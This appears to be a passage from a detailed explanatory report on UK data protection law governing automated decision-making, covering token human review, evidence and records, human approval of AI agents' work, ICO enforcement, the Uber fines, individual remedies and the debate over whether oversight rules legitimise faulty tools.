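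The interval does not account for differences between planted errors and real ones. A lender might plant mistyped incomes, which are easy to spot, while its software's real mistakes come from mishandling self-employed earnings. If the reviewers who caught 19% of the 80 real errors also caught 40% of the planted ones, the test would overstate how well they catch real errors. Planting errors too often also inflates the result, because people look harder when they expect to find something.

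A test should also include correct recommendations, to measure how often reviewers wrongly reverse them. If a system makes 80 errors in 1,000 decisions and reviewers catch 40% of them, they correct 32. If they also reverse more than 32 of the 920 correct outputs, or about 3.5%, review adds more errors than it corrects. Neither the statute nor the ICO's draft sets a minimum catch rate, and comparing errors corrected with errors added is a better starting point than an arbitrary target.

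Planted errors can test whether reviewers catch mistakes about facts and rules, such as a misread payslip. They work less well for predictions, because nobody can know whether a fictitious borrower would have repaid. They also measure reviewers' average performance, whereas Article 22A concerns human involvement in each decision, so a good test result doesn't show that anyone opened a particular applicant's file.

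### Which records would let an outsider judge the review?

The ICO advises controllers to record how a person was involved in a decision, but its draft does not specify what the record should contain. A regulator, court or auditor would be able to assess the review if the controller kept:

- the automated output, the version of the software and the information available to the reviewer
- the times at which the reviewer opened the case and decided it, and the time at which the decision took effect
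- any view the reviewer recorded before seeing the score, the final decision and a reason specific to the case
- the instructions, training and workload targets that applied at the time
- the results of planted-error tests and of checks on accepted outputs, including differences between groups of people.

Time records are better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. If a manager rejected 30 applicants in a minute, she did not read their answers. If she kept one file open for six minutes, she may have read it or been doing something else. A specific reason, such as "the gap in 2023 was parental leave", is stronger evidence because she had to find it in the file, although an employer should make sure that software does not write it for her.

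Uber lacked records of this kind in the Amsterdam case about deactivated drivers. These records are also personal data about the reviewers, so the controller needs to justify collecting them and should keep only what it needs to check the process.

### What belongs in the DPIA and the supplier contract?

A controller should plan the review in its DPIA, before it starts using the system. The ICO requires a DPIA if ADM is likely to create a high risk to people, and the DPIA must describe how the controller will reduce that risk. Adding a reviewer does not necessarily remove this duty. The older recruitment draft also requires a DPIA for partly automated recruitment decisions, because it treats them as high risk, as it does fully automated ones.

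The ICO's *DPIAs*, a chapter of its 2026 recruitment report, calls for DPIAs to describe each stage at which AI processes personal data, including any solely automated decisions, and any margin of error that could affect fairness. Many employers fell well short. One used AI to score interviews conducted by a chatbot. Asked in its DPIA whether this was ADM, the employer answered "unsure". It rated the remaining risk as very high but neither took steps to reduce it nor consulted the ICO before going ahead. At another employer, one member of the legal team wrote, reviewed and approved a DPIA that consisted largely of yes-or-no answers and identified no risks.

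If an employer relies on human review to reduce the risk, the DPIA should state how many cases each reviewer will handle, how long each case should take, what errors the employer expects and how it will test whether reviewers find them. In the example with 10,000 applications, a DPIA that provided for a full review of every application but allowed only 40 hours would be inconsistent. The employer should also decide in advance what test result would make it stop using the tool or switch to automation with safeguards.

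Employers often cannot supply these details. Most of the DPIAs the ICO saw gave only a limited description of how the tool worked. The ICO thinks this may reflect a gap in knowledge between developers and their customers. A supplier that handles personal data on the employer's instructions (a processor) must help with the DPIA. The ICO advises employers to document each party's role, review outsourced tools regularly and make sure they can modify the tools or change supplier.

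To support real review, a contract would need to require the supplier to disclose known errors, including how they differ between groups, and to explain the main factors behind each score. The employer would also need access to the logs, a way to hide scores until reviewers have recorded their own view, and permission to insert test cases. The supplier should have to give notice before changing the model, because a test with planted errors run in March may reveal little about the version recruiters use in June.

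### Where should a person approve an AI agent's work?

The ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents on 8 October 2026. It defines an agent as a system based on a large language model that can use tools, memory and its environment with some autonomy to complete a task (National Law Review, *UK regulator launches call for evidence on agentic AI*, 2026). The ICO's Richard Nevinson said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, 2026). The regulator has also questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about recent incidents in agent testing (TLT, *The ICO's Agentic AI Call For Evidence*, 2026).

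Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises the expectations that the ICO published with its questions. A controller must consider whether the ADM provisions apply to the whole workflow, since several small decisions can together have a significant effect on someone. The Amsterdam court reasoned similarly when it considered Uber's fares as a whole instead of trip by trip. The ICO adds that human input at one point in a chain of automated decisions is not necessarily meaningful. It wants people to be involved at "critical moments" and organisations to keep logs that let them reconstruct what happened.

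These are early views. The call closed on 20 November, and guidance on agents is due in spring 2027 (Malcolm, 2026, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*). The responses will also inform the statutory code on AI and automated decision-making.

Suppose a lender uses an agent to process loan applications. The agent collects bank statements, classifies payments, asks the applicant for missing documents, checks her credit file, calculates what she can afford and drafts a decision. To stay outside the ADM provisions, the lender must involve a person before the decision takes effect, so one approval should come just before the agent sends the decision.

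By the time of that approval, an earlier mistake may no longer be visible. If the agent has classified the applicant's salary as a transfer from a friend, its summary will be coherent but describe someone with no income. Small error rates also add up. If a workflow has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, about 18% of applications will contain at least one error, assuming the errors are independent. The underwriter therefore needs the original statements and a record of the earlier steps.

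A person should also approve any earlier step where the agent could in effect end the application, such as by rejecting a payslip as fake or closing the file because the applicant has not replied. If the agent closes the file, the underwriter at the end never sees it.

If the lender required approval at every step, with 200 applications a day and ten steps in each, one underwriter would receive 2,000 prompts and have about 14 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. With two approvals per application, she would have 72 seconds for each. Most of the 2,000 prompts would concern harmless actions, and refusing one would hold up the work, so she would probably learn to click "approve" without reading. This is an inference from research on automation bias and from Sargeant and colleagues' warning about frequent flags, and the effect may differ with agents.

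The ICO accepts that prompts and approval steps can add friction, but suggests that organisations may need them to keep people informed about what an agent does with their data. A lender can often inform people with a notification, which requires no decision, and keep approvals for steps that could change the outcome.

Restrictions on the agent can make many prompts unnecessary. The ICO mentions limits on the data and tools an agent can use, and suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. If the lender's agent cannot send a refusal or close a file, the underwriter does not have to watch for this. She still has to check the applications that reach her, so the log should show which statements the agent opened and which payments it left out. If she reads only the agent's summary, she is in much the same position as a recruiter who sees only a score.

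## Who can act when human review is only a formality?

The ICO and the person affected can both act against a controller whose human review is only a formality, but the ICO is much better placed to get the evidence. It can demand logs, inspect systems and question reviewers, and it can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In its work on recruitment, it has so far relied on letters and voluntary commitments. An individual can complain, sue or, if a public body took the decision, apply for judicial review. But individuals often have no reason to do so, because the controller has told them that a person made the decision.

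### What powers does the ICO have?

The ICO's main enforcement powers are in Part 6 of the Data Protection Act 2018. The DUAA strengthened the powers for gathering evidence and added the interview notice.

| Power | What the ICO can do | Possible use against token review |
|---|---|---|
| Information notice | Require information and, under the DUAA, specific documents | Obtain decision logs, reviewers' instructions and workload targets |
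| Assessment notice | Enter premises, inspect systems and watch processing take place; under the DUAA, also require an approved expert's report at the controller's expense | See how reviewers work and have an expert test the system |
| Interview notice | Require current or former staff and managers to answer questions, if it suspects a breach | Ask reviewers what they read and whether they could disagree |
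| Enforcement notice | Order a controller to take specific steps or stop processing | Stop automated rejections until safeguards are in place |
| Reprimand | Criticise a controller formally, without ordering it to do anything | Record that a review was not meaningful |
| Penalty notice | Impose a fine | Punish a failure to provide safeguards |

Suppose an employer claims that a manager considered all 700 applicants it rejected. The ICO could use an information notice to obtain the log, which might show that she rejected them all within 20 minutes, or less than two seconds each. If she said she had read the applications the day before, the ICO could question her under an interview notice. Knowingly giving a false answer is an offence, as is destroying or falsifying documents to keep them from the ICO after it has served an information or assessment notice.

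According to Mondaq, breaches of the automated decision-making provisions are subject to the 4% limit on fines. That limit, based on turnover, exceeds £17.5 million only if a company's turnover is above £437.5 million. A retailer with a turnover of £2 billion could in theory pay £80 million. A controller that wrongly treats a token review as a human decision will usually have breached Article 22C, because it will not have offered the safeguards. Whether it acted deliberately or carelessly affects the size of any fine.

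### What has the ICO done about automated decisions?

The ICO wrote to 16 organisations that were probably using ADM on jobseekers. According to the ICO's *Here’s what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the organisations have committed to acting on its recommendations. The announcement does not name them, set out what each promised or give a deadline. Neither it nor Mondaq's summary of the enforcement risks mentions any fine or enforcement notice for unlawful ADM, though the ICO may have issued one.

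The commitments are not legally binding, but an employer that has received one of the letters can hardly claim that it did not know its reviews might be inadequate. That would count against it if the ICO considered a fine. The ICO also treats ADM in recruitment and public services as a priority, so it may investigate without waiting for a complaint.

Campaigners doubt that the ICO will use its stronger powers. Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) counts two fines in a year with nearly 40,000 data protection complaints, and fewer than seven fines a year over six years with more than 220,000 complaints. These figures cover every kind of data protection problem, and they don't fully measure enforcement, because one fine can resolve many complaints and the ICO can persuade organisations to change without a fine.

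Public bodies may have even less reason to fear a fine. On its campaign page *Reset the ICO*, Open Rights Group accuses the regulator of issuing weak reprimands instead. In *ICO’s failure to enforce is putting the public at risk*, it calls for enforcement notices and, where necessary, fines against public bodies. When human review is only a token step, an enforcement notice would often be more useful than a fine because it could require a department to change how its officials check cases.

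### Why is token review so hard to prove?

The controller is the first to judge whether its own decision was solely automated. If it records that a person decided, the individual gets none of the information required by Article 22C. That information might show that the human review was a formality, but the individual can't insist on receiving it without already having evidence of this.

The timing of the decision may help her. If she applies at 9.14 on a Sunday evening and is rejected a minute later, probably nobody read her application. But the employer can easily program its system to wait a week before sending the email, so a week's delay is consistent with a careful review, a quick click or no review at all.

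She can also use the ordinary right of access in Article 15 to request her score and any reviewer's comments about her. In *Pankki S*, a 2023 case about a Finnish bank, the CJEU held that this right covers when and why staff consulted a person's data, but not normally the names of the staff. If a UK court took the same view, a rejected applicant could find out whether anyone had opened her file before the rejection went out.

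UK courts do not have to follow that ruling. However, Mishcon de Reya's *Proposed claim for judicial review* (2026), a letter to the ICO on behalf of the campaigner Jim Killock, quotes the Court of Appeal's statement in *Farley v Paymaster* that a court needs compelling legal reasons to depart from the CJEU's settled interpretation of the same words. The right of access has changed less than the rules on automated decisions, so *Pankki S* may influence UK courts more than *SCHUFA*.

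Even a complete access log would not show whether a manager had authority to change the result, or whether she had already rejected hundreds of similar applicants without reading their applications. Checking this requires her instructions and the records of her other decisions. A court can order a controller to disclose these documents during a claim, but the individual must first take the risk of starting one. The ICO can ask for them with an information notice.

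Neither Article 22A nor Article 22C specifies who must prove that human involvement was meaningful. Article 5(2) of the UK GDPR requires controllers to demonstrate that they comply with the data protection principles, including fairness and transparency. A court could reasonably expect the controller to produce evidence of its own review, as the Amsterdam appeal court did when it found Uber's evidence insufficient. Eurofound reports that the court also refused to let Uber cite trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain its algorithmic decisions.

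The ICO cannot recover a log that the controller never kept. The missing record may count against the controller, especially if it told applicants that a person considered every case. But detailed logs could show that human review was only a formality, and a controller that keeps few records may hope that nobody can prove it.

### What did the Dutch regulator have to prove against Uber?

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber for decisions in which it found no human review at all. The fine was €824,990,000, according to a summary of the decision in the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* dates the decision to 17 August 2026. It also reports that Uber calls the decision disproportionate and says its policies include human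 reviews.

Under Article 22 of the EU GDPR, the authority had to show that Uber made the decisions solely by automated means and that they significantly affected drivers. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that cooperated on the case, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The effect was easier to establish because drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked. The authority also found that Uber had told drivers too little about its automated decisions.

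The fine therefore does not show how a regulator would prove that a human review was only a formality. It covers temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent deactivations for low ratings. CNIL's list of these decisions does not include permanent deactivations for fraud, which the Amsterdam court had considered and which two employees had to approve. The authority's deputy chair, quoted in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first, but she did not have to specify how carefully.

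The ICO could impose an equally large fine for similar conduct in the UK. Uber's global turnover was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so a 4% limit would be €1.78 billion, and the Dutch fine was about 46% of that. But since February 2026 the UK has had no general ban on such decisions, so the ICO would normally have to show that Uber had failed to provide the required safeguards.

The case was also slow. La Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights association, complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The decisions dated from 2018 to 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice. Uber has appealed against the fine, which goes to the state and does not compensate the drivers. The Dutch authority also rarely fines companies. It did so in 0.03% of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to European statistics cited by PPC Land.

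### The complaint to the controller

Since 19 June 2026, every controller has needed a process for handling data protection complaints. Heaton (2026), in *No, you don't need a web form for data complaints*, explains that section 164A of the 2018 Act requires the controller to acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, make reasonable enquiries, keep the person informed and tell them the outcome. The person can complain in any way, including by phone, even if the controller offers a form.

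People can use this process if the controller has refused them Article 22C safeguards. A rejected applicant can complain that the employer wrongly classified its decision as human, and the employer must look into it. She could ask who considered her application and when, what they could see, and whether they could have changed the result. The employer still investigates itself and does not have to give her its internal logs. But if it replies that a recruiter read her answers, it has made a specific claim that the ICO or a court can test.

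It is less clear whether she must complain to the employer before going to the ICO. Som writes in *Handling data protection complaints under the DUAA* that the new law requires this. But Article 77, which Mishcon de Reya's letter quotes in full, gives people a right to complain to the ICO without requiring an earlier complaint, and the duties Heaton describes fall on controllers rather than complainants. Complaining to the employer first is still sensible, because the ICO is likely to ask how the employer responded.

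### How does the ICO choose which complaints to investigate?

The ICO must investigate complaints "to the extent appropriate" and tell complainants the outcome. It received 39,721 complaints in 2023/24 and 42,315 in 2024/25, and forecast between 45,000 and 55,000 for 2025/26 (ICO, 2025). In February 2026 it published a new framework for deciding which complaints to look into.

The ICO gives priority to complaints that involve serious harm, vulnerable people, large numbers of people or practices that an investigation could improve, according to Baker McKenzie's *ICO updates data protection complaints framework*. It also considers whether it already knows about the issue. It may do no more than record other complaints, but Mills & Reeve notes that the ICO plans to count the complaints about each organisation and may act when the total reaches a threshold.

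A single rejected applicant may struggle to meet these criteria. She knows only about her own case, and losing one job application may not look like serious harm. Her complaint is stronger if she can point to a cut-off that the employer applied to hundreds of people. But because the ICO has already studied automated recruitment, it might treat her complaint as another example of a known issue and only record it. Counting complaints does not solve the problem either, because most people who receive a token review never learn that it was token and so never complain.

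Critics object that the framework lets the ICO ignore breaches. Good Law Project says that the ICO files complaints about low or moderate harm "for information purposes only", without investigating or challenging the organisation. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026) reports that critics call the system a "digital bin".

According to Good Law Project, the ICO responds that its initial screening counts as an investigation and that it alone decides how to use its resources. *UK privacy regulator adopts risk-based triage for data protection complaints* (Boguslawski and Figueiredo, 2026) adds that the ICO still makes an initial assessment of every complaint and keeps a record. The ICO says that its old model was "stretched to its limit" and left people waiting too long. In August 2026, *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (Civil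 Service World, 2026) reported that the regulator believed it lacked the resources to meet demand.

In the leading case, *Delo* (2023), the Court of Appeal held that the ICO must receive and consider a complaint but has broad discretion over whether to investigate further. It can stop after telling the person whether a breach is likely. Killock's lawyers argue that it must therefore do enough work to form that view. They cite *Land Hessen* (C-768/21), in which the CJEU said a regulator may decline to take corrective action on an established breach only in exceptional cases.

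Their argument is strongest where the ICO records a complaint without taking a view on whether the controller broke the law, and weaker where the ICO uses the complaint for a wider investigation. The Upper Tribunal accepted a wider investigation as a possible outcome in *Killock and Veale*, and the Court of Appeal agreed in *Delo*. In June 2026 Good Law Project said it would watch how the ICO applied the framework and take legal action if the ICO used it to ignore valid complaints.

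### Can a tribunal make the ICO act?

If the ICO does not deal with a complaint or give an update within three months, the person can ask the First-tier Tribunal for an order under section 166 of the 2018 Act. The tribunal can order the ICO to take appropriate steps, but it cannot decide whether the controller broke the law.

Solicitors Journal's *Fox v Information Commissioner* describes a 2026 case that shows the limits and practical value of this route. Kathryn Fox, who worked at a school, complained in December 2024 that several organisations had shared her data improperly. The ICO at first examined only the school. After she applied to the tribunal, it reopened her complaint and examined the other organisations too, issuing its last outcomes in early 2026. The tribunal then dismissed her application because the ICO had answered every part of the complaint. She got a fuller investigation,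 but no ruling on whether her rights had been breached.

### Court orders and compensation

A person can take the controller to court without waiting for the ICO. The ICO's decision on a complaint does not affect that right, according to a standard ICO statement quoted in The National Archives' *Katherine Bishop v The Information Commissioner*. Under section 167 of the 2018 Act, a court that finds an infringement of the person's rights can order the controller to comply. It could, for example, order a lender to explain a refusal and have a person review it.

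Such an order might come too late if somebody else has filled the job, but it could still help a borrower or a driver who wants to return to a platform. Dutch courts can add a penalty for delay. After the Amsterdam rulings, Uber had to pay €584,000, and the sum was due to rise by €4,000 for each further day it failed to comply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

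Article 82 of the UK GDPR and section 168 of the 2018 Act also allow compensation for financial loss and distress. In *Farley v Paymaster*, a case about pension statements sent to the wrong addresses, the Court of Appeal held in 2025 that distress need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. People can therefore claim for minor distress, but they must still show that the breach caused the harm.

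Compensation can be difficult to win after a token review. The warehouse applicant might prove that nobody read her form, but the retailer could reply that a careful manager would also have rejected her. With 900 applicants for 20 jobs, the average chance of success was about 2%. She might recover something for distress or a lost opportunity, but she could not simply claim the wages from the job. The cost and risk of a claim will often outweigh what she could win.

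### Why are group claims limited?

Grouping many small claims would make them more affordable, but UK law makes it hard to claim on behalf of people who have not signed up. Section 187 of the 2018 Act lets qualifying non-profit bodies complain or sue for people who authorise them. In 2021 the government decided not to let these bodies act without authorisation, although Article 80(2) of the GDPR would have allowed it.

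The Supreme Court blocked another route the same year in *Lloyd v Google*. Richard Lloyd wanted to claim compensation for about four million iPhone users whom Google had allegedly tracked without consent. The court held that the Data Protection Act 1998 did not entitle them to compensation merely because Google had broken the law. Each would have to show damage, which Lloyd had not tried to do. The court left open the possibility of seeking a ruling on a shared legal question first and then bringing individual claims.

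A group of rejected applicants could try that approach. If the employer's software automatically rejected everyone who scored below 60, a court could decide for all of them whether this was automated decision-making. This would be harder if the employer said that managers had reviewed the applications. The managers may have read some applicants' answers but not others', so the claimants might not all have the same case.

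Dutch law is more helpful to groups. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a foundation is pursuing a collective action over how Uber allocates rides. It alleges that software allocates them without human intervention and thereby determines what drivers can earn. The court has not necessarily accepted these allegations.

In the UK, an association could still follow the French drivers' example by collecting authorisations and making one complaint to the ICO. A complaint for 170 people would fit the ICO's triage criteria better than one person's. But the organisers would first have to find those people, and an employer's rejected applicants do not usually know each other.

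### Judicial review and equality law

Judicial review lets a court examine whether a public body acted lawfully. The claimant must act promptly, normally within three months, and obtain the court's permission. If she can appeal to a tribunal, the court will usually expect her to do that first. The public body has a duty of candour, so it must explain its decision-making openly to the court. This can reveal facts about an official's review that a claimant could not discover alone.

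The claimant may not need to prove that the decision was solely automated. Since *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), the courts have held that officials with discretion may follow a policy but must remain willing to consider exceptions. An official who always follows a software recommendation may break this rule, even if her involvement is enough to keep the decision outside the ADM provisions. This argument would apply to Home Office decisions based on IPIC recommendations if the evidence showed that officials never considered departing from them.

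Public bodies must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had failed to do this when it used live facial recognition, because it had never tried to establish whether the software had a racial or sex bias. The force relied partly on officers checking each match before acting, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for testing the software and noted that people also make mistakes. The ruling is a useful precedent against the argument that human review makes bias testing unnecessary.

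The Equality Act 2010 applies to private employers and lenders as well, and a rejected applicant can claim that a score is indirectly discriminatory even if a manager approved the rejection. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), the Supreme Court held that claimants challenging a promotion test only had to show that it disadvantaged both them and their group. They did not have to explain why older and ethnic minority staff did worse. This matters when nobody outside the supplier understands how a score works.

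Section 136 of the Act also requires the employer to show that it did not discriminate, once the claimant establishes facts from which a court could infer discrimination. But those facts are usually figures on how different groups fared, and the employer holds them. A court cannot infer that a score is biased merely because the employer keeps it secret.

Claims may also settle before a court can examine the system. In 2024 Uber Eats paid a settlement to Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier who had lost access to the platform after failed facial recognition checks. The case ended without a judgment on whether the checks were discriminatory.

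### What will the code of practice change?

SI 2026/425 requires the ICO to write a code of practice on automated decisions and the development and use of AI, but it places no new duties on businesses. The code must also address children's data. An independent panel will examine the draft, except for matters of national security. The government must then put the code before Parliament, where either House can reject it. Mondaq expects it to take effect in 2027.

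A controller that departs from ordinary ICO guidance can argue that the regulator has misunderstood the law, and a court may give the guidance whatever weight it thinks right. In a relevant case, however, a court must take the code into account, and so must the ICO when it considers enforcement. Breaking the code will not by itself be unlawful. The court will still decide whether the controller breached the UK GDPR, and it can disagree with the code's reading of Article 22A.

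The code's effect on token review depends largely on how specific it is about evidence. Suppose it advises employers to record when a reviewer opened each application and what she could see. An employer without these records could still argue that its manager read every form, but the judge would have to consider why the employer had ignored the code. If the code says only that involvement should be "active" and "genuine", the judge will have little more guidance than the current draft provides.

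The code will not give individuals a new right to see the controller's logs. If an employer tells a job applicant that a recruiter rejected her, she will still need an access request, a court order or an ICO investigation to find out what the recruiter did.

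## Did the 2025 reform weaken human oversight?

The reform weakened human oversight before decisions, because most controllers no longer need one of three narrow grounds to let software decide alone. It kept the right to a human review afterwards and put into statute the rule that a token reviewer does not count. The government and the ICO considered this a good balance. Critics wanted Parliament to keep the default protection and to limit ministers' power to redefine the main terms. Ben Green, a US researcher, makes the more basic objection that rules requiring human oversight can make bad tools look safe.

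### The case for the reform

Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister who introduced the bill in the House of Lords, told peers in November 2024 that Article 22 was unclear and "holds us back". Organisations were unsure when they could automate a decision and which safeguards applied. In her speech, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, she said this led to "hollow attempts at token human involvement". The bill would set out the safeguards more clearly and state that human involvement must be meaningful.

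The old Article 22 did encourage token human review. An employer without a valid ground under it had to involve a person or stop using the software, and the cheapest option was to have someone click through the rejections. The employer can now admit that software decides, but it still has a reason to falsely claim that a person was meaningfully involved, because it would then owe applicants no Article 22C safeguards.

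The technology industry also supported the change. techUK's *briefing on automated decision making in the Data (Use and Access) Bill* argues that most automated decisions are low-risk, and gives service personalisation, faster logins and initial credit eligibility checks as examples. The first two are weak arguments for reform, because Article 22 covered only decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect, which personalisation and logins seldom have. Credit checks are a better example, since they can determine whether someone gets a loan.

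The ICO took a similar view to the government, but the commissioner acknowledged in the *Information Commissioner's response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill* that automated decisions without special category data would no longer be subject to "a prohibition with exceptions". He supported this change partly because of the role the bill gave to meaningful human involvement. After the Lords debates, he recognised in the *Information Commissioner's updated response to the Data (Use and Access) (DUA) Bill* that many stakeholders wanted to keep the prohibition, and he left the decision to Parliament. The ICO's guidance already required human involvement to be meaningful, so the Act confirmed the regulator's existing approach on this point.

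### What did people lose?

The main loss is the default rule in Article 22, which required a controller to show that an exception applied before software could take a significant decision alone. The Ada Lovelace Institute objected in its *Policy briefing* (2025) that the bill made individuals responsible for enforcing their rights, when companies should have to demonstrate why automation was permissible. This fairly describes the change for ordinary data, although a controller still needs a lawful basis and must provide the safeguards even if nobody sues.

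Fourteen signatories, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, Big Brother Watch and the Bishop of Oxford, told MPs in a joint letter that the reform removed people's ability to choose whether to be subject to automated decisions (Marcus, Chaggar, Coldicutt and colleagues, 2025, *Data Use and Access Bill*). This overstates the choice people had. Explicit consent was only one of three exceptions to the earlier restriction on such decisions. A lender that needed an automated decision for a contract, or an authority acting under a suitable law, did not have to ask for consent.

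The letter also argued that the old prohibition made organisations document their use of automation early, because they had to identify an exception. The ICO's recruitment research casts doubt on how well this worked, since many employers operating under Article 22 had not realised that they were probably taking solely automated decisions. Their practice might have been worse without the prohibition, but it did not reliably make them examine their systems.

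In Hansard's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), Lord Kamall, a Conservative peer, said that before the reform an online bank had rejected his application for an account after two weeks and told him that it did not legally have to explain why. Data protection law already gave him rights if software alone had made a significant decision about him. The bank's reply suggests either that a person was involved or that those rights did little to help him.

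Critics had a stronger argument about special category data. The government's impact assessment relied on the stricter rules for such data to reduce the risk of discrimination. Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* argues that other data can stand in for a protected characteristic, and that special category data does not cover all of those characteristics. Sex, age and nationality are outside the category, as are postcodes and, according to the joint letter, regional accents. An employer's software could reject people from certain postcodes without triggering Article 22B, even if most of those people belonged to one ethnic group. The Equality Act would still apply, but an applicant would have to find evidence of the pattern.

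The Public Law Project cites the algorithm that downgraded A-level results in 2020 and SyRI, a Dutch system that used data such as water bills to look for welfare fraud. Both caused harm without using sensitive data, which supports the argument that the type of data is a poor guide to how serious a decision is. They are weaker evidence for the old rule, because Article 22 was in force in both countries in 2020 and did not prevent the A-level downgrades.

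Trade unions had opposed similar changes in an earlier bill. In *Data Protection and Digital Information Bill* (2023), the TUC, a federation of trade unions, called on MPs to oppose "reduced protections against automated decision making" and weaker consultation rights. In 2024, it published its own bill on AI at work, with rights for workers and jobseekers and duties on employers.

### What did they keep, and what is clearer?

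People kept the right to have a person review an automated decision, and that right now applies even if the controller relies on legitimate interests. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who moved many of the Lords amendments, was therefore wrong to say that protection would apply "only" to decisions using sensitive data. He was more accurate in the same speech when he said that other decisions would have weaker safeguards (Hansard, 2025).

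Some of the critics' other concerns also look weaker against the full text of the law. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that controllers could take months or years to answer a challenge, but the general one-month deadline applies to requests under Article 22C. The joint letter said that people who objected to automated decisions would have to prove that their objection outweighed the controller's interests. Under Article 21 of the UK GDPR, however, a controller that relies on legitimate interests or a public task must itself demonstrate compelling grounds to continue. An objection may still come too late, because an online lender can refuse an application before the applicant knows there is anything to object to.

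The Act makes the safeguards clearer by putting them all in one article, and a controller cannot avoid them by having an employee sign decisions unread. But Baroness Jones went too far when she told peers that the clause was meant to "make sure that there is meaningful human involvement". The definition of meaningful involvement determines whether a person gets the safeguards, and for most decisions it does not require anyone to be involved. The Public Law Project points out that a rubber-stamped decision is now lawful in principle if it uses no special category data.

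The Act does not define "meaningful". In opposition, Baroness Jones had tabled an amendment to the previous government's bill that would have required reviewers to be competent and trained, to understand the data and to have the power to change the decision. As a minister, she argued against defining the term in the new bill and preferred to leave it to regulations. Her earlier amendment would have settled some of the points on which controllers must now consult the ICO's guidance.

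Article 22C is also vague about when and how controllers must inform people. The Public Law Project feared that controllers would publish general information in an obscure privacy notice instead of telling each person about the decision. A general notice would be hard to reconcile with the duty to provide information about decisions taken in relation to the individual, but the Act does not expressly require controllers to notify people when a decision is made or to give them a personal explanation. The repealed section 14 did require written notice, though only for decisions authorised by law.

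### How much can ministers change?

The signatories to the joint letter warned that ministers could remove whole categories of decisions from the safeguards by declaring human involvement meaningful or the effects insignificant. This is largely right, given the wording of Article 22D. They were less accurate in describing the powers as free from meaningful parliamentary scrutiny, since both Houses must approve the regulations. But Parliament cannot normally amend them, so MPs who support one change and oppose another in the same regulations must accept or reject both.

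The Public Law Project gives the example of software that suspends someone's Universal Credit because it predicts fraud. A minister might try to classify the suspension as an interim step without a significant effect. That would probably fail, because suspending a statutory benefit arguably has a legal effect, and Article 22D does not let ministers redefine what counts as a legal effect. A minister could more easily classify a fraud check that only delays a payment as having no significant effect.

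### Can oversight rules make bad tools look safe?

People debating the reform mostly assume that more human involvement is better. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, questions that assumption. He examined 41 policy documents from around the world that required or recommended some form of human oversight of public sector algorithms. They included 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight sets of policy guidance and ten documents about risk assessment tools in US criminal justice and child welfare.

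He argues that these policies ask people to do things that research suggests they cannot do reliably, such as catch mistaken or biased predictions. The policies nevertheless permit a tool because a person checks it, so a government can adopt a faulty system without fixing it. When the system causes harm, the agency and the supplier can blame the official who approved the output.

The legitimising effect of human involvement has some experimental support. In a study by Sele and Chugunova, cited by the Ada Lovelace Institute, participants were 7% more likely to support automated decisions when a human was involved, although human involvement generally reduced accuracy. UK departments also use human involvement to justify their tools. The Public Law Project notes that the Department for Work and Pensions presents it as a key safeguard in its fraud detection work.

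Green wants what he calls institutional oversight to replace human oversight as the central safeguard, but he does not propose abandoning human oversight or banning algorithms. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works and that the algorithm improves officials' decisions. The agency would then have to publish the justification and obtain approval through a democratic process. It could not use a tool that violated fundamental rights, was unsuited to the decision or was untrustworthy, even with a human reviewer.

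Under this system, before DWP could use its model for benefit advances to refer any claimant, it would have to test whether officials could distinguish fraudulent requests from legitimate ones and publish the results. A promise that an official would make every decision to refuse an advance would not be enough. Current law requires only a DPIA, which the controller usually approves itself and does not have to publish.

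The Public Law Project agrees with Green that a human in the loop is no "panacea" but considers it a safety net while the UK lacks better legislation. On this view, his evidence is a reason to add other safeguards before removing human involvement. The reform made the human check optional for most decisions without requiring the kind of prior justification Green recommends. It may lead to fewer token reviewers, but it does not address his concern about the tools.

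Another reply is that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Green himself cites the argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context. An official who predicts fraud no better than software can still consider why a claimant missed an appointment. This argument is stronger for decisions that require discretion than for calculating a tax bill.

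Green's proposal could also keep a poor existing process in place. He acknowledges evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately, fairly and consistently than public servants. If a department must prove that a tool works but not that its officials decide well without it, it may keep the less accurate option. A sensible version of the test would compare officials using the tool with both officials working alone and the tool alone.

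Public approval has its own weaknesses. Elected representatives can judge whether a purpose is acceptable, but they may be no better than officials at assessing error rates, and a popular anti-fraud tool could win approval even if most of its mistakes fell on a small group. Sargeant and colleagues ask the narrower question of which interface design is most likely to make human involvement effective. Their work could supply some of the evidence Green wants agencies to produce.

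### Would the critics' proposals fix the problem?

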